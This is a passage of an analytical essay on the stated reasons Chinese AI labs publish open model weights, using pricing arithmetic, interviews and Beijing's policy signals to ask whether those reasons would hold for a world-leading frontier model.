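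Zhipu would then depend more on its competitors' policies than on its own. If DeepSeek used its new safety rules to withhold a frontier model, and others followed, Zhipu could close its flagship without losing many developers to a free competitor. Zhipu has announced that its next model will be significantly larger than GLM-5.4, but the announcement Yicai reported did not include a plan to publish its weights.

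## Which of the stated reasons would still apply at the frontier

None of the five companies has yet had the world's best model, so none has had to decide whether to publish it. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked second on one index at launch.

| Company | Main reason given | Form of the statement | Conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Restraint, which earns goodwill, unites the team and improves the odds of reaching AGI | A flat "will not" in 2024, a hedged forecast about the strongest model in 2026 | Since December 2026, a safety review that gets stricter near the frontier | Flagships open so far |
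| Alibaba | Users of open models buy cloud computing | General commitments to "Qwen", and one promise with a model and a date | None stated, but the general commitments don't mention the flagship | Qwen3.8-Max open; Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen4-Max closed |
| Baidu | People are more willing to try an open model | An explanation, and promises about named models | Each promise covers only the models it names | ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash open; ERNIE 5.0 closed |
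| Moonshot | Reputation, outside engineering and honest testing | Explanations, and promises with dates a few days ahead | Large hosts of K3 need a separate agreement | K3 and K3.1 Pro open |
| Zhipu | Developers who become customers, and trust abroad | A description in its prospectus, and a plan without a date for GLM-5.4 | Safety evaluation and "responsible" release | GLM-5.2 open; GLM-5-Turbo closed; GLM-5.4 sold through an API first |

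Outsiders could check only the promises that named a model and a date, and none of those covered a model better than everyone else's. To test the stated reasons, suppose that one company trains a model clearly ahead of all others, open or closed, and expects competitors to take six months to match it. It can keep the weights private and be the only company selling access to a model that good for those months, or it can publish them.

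### Adoption and reputation

*China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping* is an aiproem interview with Tiezhen Wang, who helped Asian laboratories publish their models on Hugging Face until May 2026. He explains how executives came to accept giving away a model that had cost tens of millions to train. Their models were not very good, he says, so they stood no chance competing on marketing alone, but an open release at least made people remember them. Moonshot had been spending tens of millions of yuan a year on advertising Kimi, and the users this attracted soon left.

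This reasoning assumes the laboratory's model is not the best. Wang calls a top score among open models the best advertisement a laboratory can have, but a top score among all models would advertise a closed service just as well, and ChatGPT became famous even though no one could download its model.

American distrust of Chinese companies would still be a reason for openness at the frontier. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company went back to releasing its flagship models openly partly for fame and partly because Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company. The Jamestown Foundation reports his view that Zhipu has to be open to enter the American market. Having the world's best model would not remove that distrust, and might deepen it by drawing more attention from Washington. Zhipu could avoid some of it by licensing a closed model to an American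 cloud company to run on American servers. Its revenue-sharing arrangement with Amazon for GLM-5.3 suggests that such deals are possible.

The economics paper *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes another benefit of adoption, which is that a model's owner can learn from how developers customise and use it, and so improve the next model. The paper weighs this benefit against the higher short-term revenue from a closed API and against what rivals learn from the open model. For a company in third place, the benefit probably outweighs those drawbacks. The case is weaker for the leader, because it has less to learn from others and its rivals have more to learn from it.

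### Cheaper serving

Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek can sell a model it gives away because nobody else can run it as cheaply. In the leaked transcript of his May investor meeting, he also says that open weights don't affect the business while DeepSeek earns six times its costs, but would if it wanted to earn a hundred times. Another company might then run the same model at twenty times DeepSeek's cost and still charge less.

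His remark amounts to a rule about pricing. If serving one unit of use costs the developer 1 and the cheapest outside host *k*, a developer with open weights can charge slightly less than *k* before customers leave. With closed weights, it can charge *p*, the most that customers will pay for this model when the alternative is the next best one. Publishing the weights therefore costs the developer nothing if *p* is no higher than *k*, and *p* − *k* on every unit sold if it is higher.

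Suppose serving a model costs DeepSeek 1 unit and the cheapest other host 6. If customers would pay at most 6, DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing the model. If it had the best model in the world and customers would pay 10, publishing would cut its profit from 9 units to 5, because the other host could offer the same model for 6. If that host's costs were only 2, publishing would cut DeepSeek's profit from 9 to 1.

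Reaching the frontier would probably weaken the financial case for openness. Customers would pay more because no other model would be as good. The cheapest host's costs would fall because the best model would attract better hosts, including American cloud companies with more and newer chips than DeepSeek has.

Moonshot has dealt with this through its licence, which requires large hosts of K3 to negotiate. Moonshot can then keep their prices up even if they run the model more cheaply than it does. Wang thinks such terms are fair. He told Lo (2026), in *OpenAI or Deepseek?*, that individuals should use a model free and cloud companies should share what they earn from it. He added that the developer has a head start anyway, because others need engineering time to get a new model running. With such a licence, a developer could therefore keep a frontier model open after losing its cost advantage,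 at least where courts would enforce the terms.

Alibaba's reason is a variation on this, because it wants to sell computing rather than the model. Asked at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025 how Alibaba profits from its generosity, Joe Tsai replied, "We don't make money from AI." He compared the cloud to a hotel, where guests rent a room and pay for extra services instead of building one themselves.

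The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported his remarks in April 2026. The newspaper put Alibaba's cloud margins in single digits and those of OpenAI and Anthropic at about 40% to 50%, because only they control who serves their models. The figures may not measure the same kind of margin, but a gap that large would tempt any cloud company with an equally good model to keep it closed. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is consistent with this.

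### What a short lead earns

Liang's oldest argument is that secrecy protects a lead only briefly, but even a brief lead can be valuable. Suppose serving the leading model costs 100 million yuan a month, and the developer can charge ten times that while the weights are closed but only twice that once other hosts have them. For the same amount of use, publishing would cut monthly revenue from 1 billion yuan to 200 million. Over six months the developer would give up 4.8 billion yuan, or about three months of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending in 2026.

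Liang doubts that such leads last. He told investors in May that Anthropic's advantage in coding agents came from being early and would soon disappear. In October an Anthropic model still ranked first on the index where K3.1 Pro came second, though that index covers much more than coding. Liang also said that being a few months earlier or later makes a difference.

His own research plans raise a more serious difficulty. In the translation published by The Low Down, he says DeepSeek wants its next model to be useful first to its own researchers, so that they can build the one after it faster. He thinks progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. If he is right, publishing the best model also speeds up competitors' research, while keeping it private might turn a six-month lead into a longer one. This matters less if the model is only slightly ahead, because competitors who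 already have something nearly as useful would gain little from the weights.

### Researchers who want credit

Wang says researchers bring a preference for openness from universities, where others must be able to verify a result. They also want recognition. An engineer at a large company can work on a project for years without anyone outside hearing of it, whereas people know exactly who contributed to DeepSeek's models. Both motives would still apply if the employer were at the frontier, where it would need the scarcest researchers of all.

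But a company can give researchers much of what they want without publishing its best model. Wang says some companies hold back their best models and release something else as a perk to keep researchers happy. Baidu kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 but published a long technical report that gave the team public credit. Liang told investors that people stay at DeepSeek partly because they want to work somewhere that can build AGI. The company with the world's best model could offer that whether or not it released the model.

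Alibaba may well have lost people it valued by turning away from openness, since Lin Junyang and several colleagues left in the spring of 2026 amid disagreements over strategy. But it still trained Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max without them. DeepSeek lost important researchers even while it was publishing everything they worked on. The wish for credit therefore gives a leading company a lasting reason to publish research, but a much weaker one to publish its flagship's weights.

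### A founder's mission

Someone who believed in openness for its own sake would keep publishing even at a loss. Liang's case for restraint rests partly on this kind of belief, and one of his arguments applies most to a leader. In the transcript he says that a company hoping to take 5% of the world's output will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until a company takes too little to survive. His example is OpenAI, which thought it could have the market to itself and kept facing challengers.

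A leader could satisfy that argument with low prices alone, so Liang would also have to believe that sharing the model itself matters and still be able to act on that belief.

Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* reported in March 2025 that Liang was reluctant to accept outside money that might change the company's openness. He has since accepted a lot of outside money but kept control. IT之家 puts his direct and indirect stake at about 67% after the second funding round. The 31 new investors invested through a partnership run by a company he owns 99% of, so they share in the gains but don't manage the stake.

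Other people will still have ways to press Liang. According to Liu, state-owned investors supplied as much as 27% of the second round, and a former venture capitalist became DeepSeek's chief financial officer in September. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) warns that investors and employees could leave together after five years, when the first round's lock-up ends and staff options become available. Liang also says that he governs by consensus and can steer his colleagues only a little. That would make it hard for him to close a model against their wishes, or to publish one if they came to care more about money.

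ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to get resources for his research. Hassabis later found that he no longer had the final say over what the lab produced, and he resigned from Google in August 2026. Liang has avoided that arrangement, and his control keeps other people from changing his open-release policy, but he could still change it himself.

### Meta's change of policy

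Meta moved away from open flagship models even though Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares that carry extra votes. His July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, gave reasons much like those of the Chinese executives. He expected open models to become a standard that many companies would improve, as Linux had. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's. He thought publishing any one model would give away little, because competitors would soon have others as good. Meta could also afford it, he wrote, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

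He had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April that Meta would keep publishing its models as long as doing so helped the company, and that it would hold back a model if new abilities made its release irresponsible. In July 2025, while setting up a lab to build "superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that releasing some very large models might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

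Meta stopped publishing its flagship models even though its new one, Muse Spark, was not the best in the world. It also did not need revenue from selling access, since advertising paid for its research. Meta's reason for openness looked like one of the most durable any company has given, but it lasted less than two years after the letter.

The Chinese companies would lose more than Meta by closing their models. Meta, as an American company, did not need to let American customers download its open model, Llama, to win their trust. If Moonshot closed Kimi, developers could switch to a free DeepSeek or GLM model, whereas Meta had few strong open competitors at home. Moonshot also had to turn away subscribers because it lacked chips, so other hosts could serve K3 to people Moonshot couldn't. Meta had far more computing power.

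The need for income, however, gives some Chinese developers a reason to close their models. Moonshot and Zhipu have no advertising business to pay for free models, and DeepSeek relies on investors for much of its spending. Meta closed its flagship even though it didn't need the income, so a company that does need it might close one sooner. Official encouragement did not keep Meta's flagship open either. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, but left the decision to release them to developers.

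### What Beijing wants

China's president, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the same week Moonshot launched K3. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must always remain under human control, and near the end he called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". He did not mention model weights or say what any company should release.

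Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks officials have not settled how to balance openness against security. Some commentators took the first remark as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

Some of the government's reasons for wanting open models don't depend on any company's profits. The Jamestown Foundation explains that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run downloaded weights offline on confidential data, and no provider can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can adjust their products to a published model. A Chinese law professor whom the foundation cites expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

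Officials could make a company keep its models open without passing a law. DeepSeek has state investors and needs regulators' approval for the Shanghai listing it wants, so Liang would have to take an informal request seriously. Officials can also change what engineers want by rewarding open-source work. Wang says students can earn academic credit for it, and that Shenzhen offers contributors points towards housing.

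So far this pressure seems light. ByteDance has kept its main models closed, and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights four months after Xi's speech, and neither company appears to have suffered for it.

Beijing could also end open releases whatever Liang or Yang had said. According to Jamestown, the commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In May, at a discussion organised by the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. The proposal is not yet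 law, but it would put a world-leading model in one of the two stricter levels.

Two of the explanations for Beijing's tolerance would also stop applying at the frontier. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Jamestown that publishing weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to do serious harm with them, and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. Webster adds that a country slightly behind can watch the leader run into trouble first and block its own releases in time. Both explanations assume that American models are ahead. If a Chinese model led the world, its weights would give the United States something new, and Chinese officials could no longer wait to see what problems a more advanced foreign model caused.

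Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a ban, because the state already monitors online communication closely. He thinks a cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI can help design a pathogen, would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and let the releases continue.

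The motive for any restrictions also matters. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it is unclear whether talk of restrictions comes from worry about uncontrollable AI or about losing know-how to foreigners. Officials worried about know-how would have the most to protect once a Chinese company was ahead. That company's leader might even welcome an order to close the model, because the company would not have to explain closing it as a commercial choice.

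### Forced closure or a lasting mix

In the same DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sets out why some observers think Chinese companies can't keep publishing for much longer. Bigger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue and are more tempted to keep their models closed. Stronger models are also more dangerous to release. She reads Xi's speech as a sign that China is not yet ready to give up open models, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Wang told Lo there is "a real risk" that laboratories will close their models if they can't earn money from their research.

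Liang's remarks about chips support the argument from cost. He guessed that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in the largest Chinese ones. He said training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, which DeepSeek couldn't afford even with all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. A company that did raise enough would owe its investors a much larger return. But Moonshot came close to the frontier with K3 two months later, so a company may not need to match the size of the largest American models to compete with them.

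Other analysts expect open and closed models to continue side by side. Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business strategy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the South China Morning Post that a model is only one layer of a product, and that most AI companies combine open and closed parts. Wang suggests that a laboratory could publish a ready-to-use model and sell the base model underneath it, which customers need for deeper changes. Meinhardt and colleagues, however, call the long-term viability of these businesses uncertain.

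These views conflict less than they appear to. If a company publishes small models and sells access to its best one, as Alibaba already does most of the time, Yue would see a normal mixture of open and closed models, but a developer who had been relying on open flagships would see the company as closing its models.

The remaining disagreement is about flagship models, and it depends on whether a laboratory can fund its next model with income from one that others can host. Moonshot's agreements with large hosts and Zhipu's revenue-sharing with Amazon are attempts to make that possible. Zhipu publishes audited accounts, so investors should be able to see whether this income grows as fast as its research spending.
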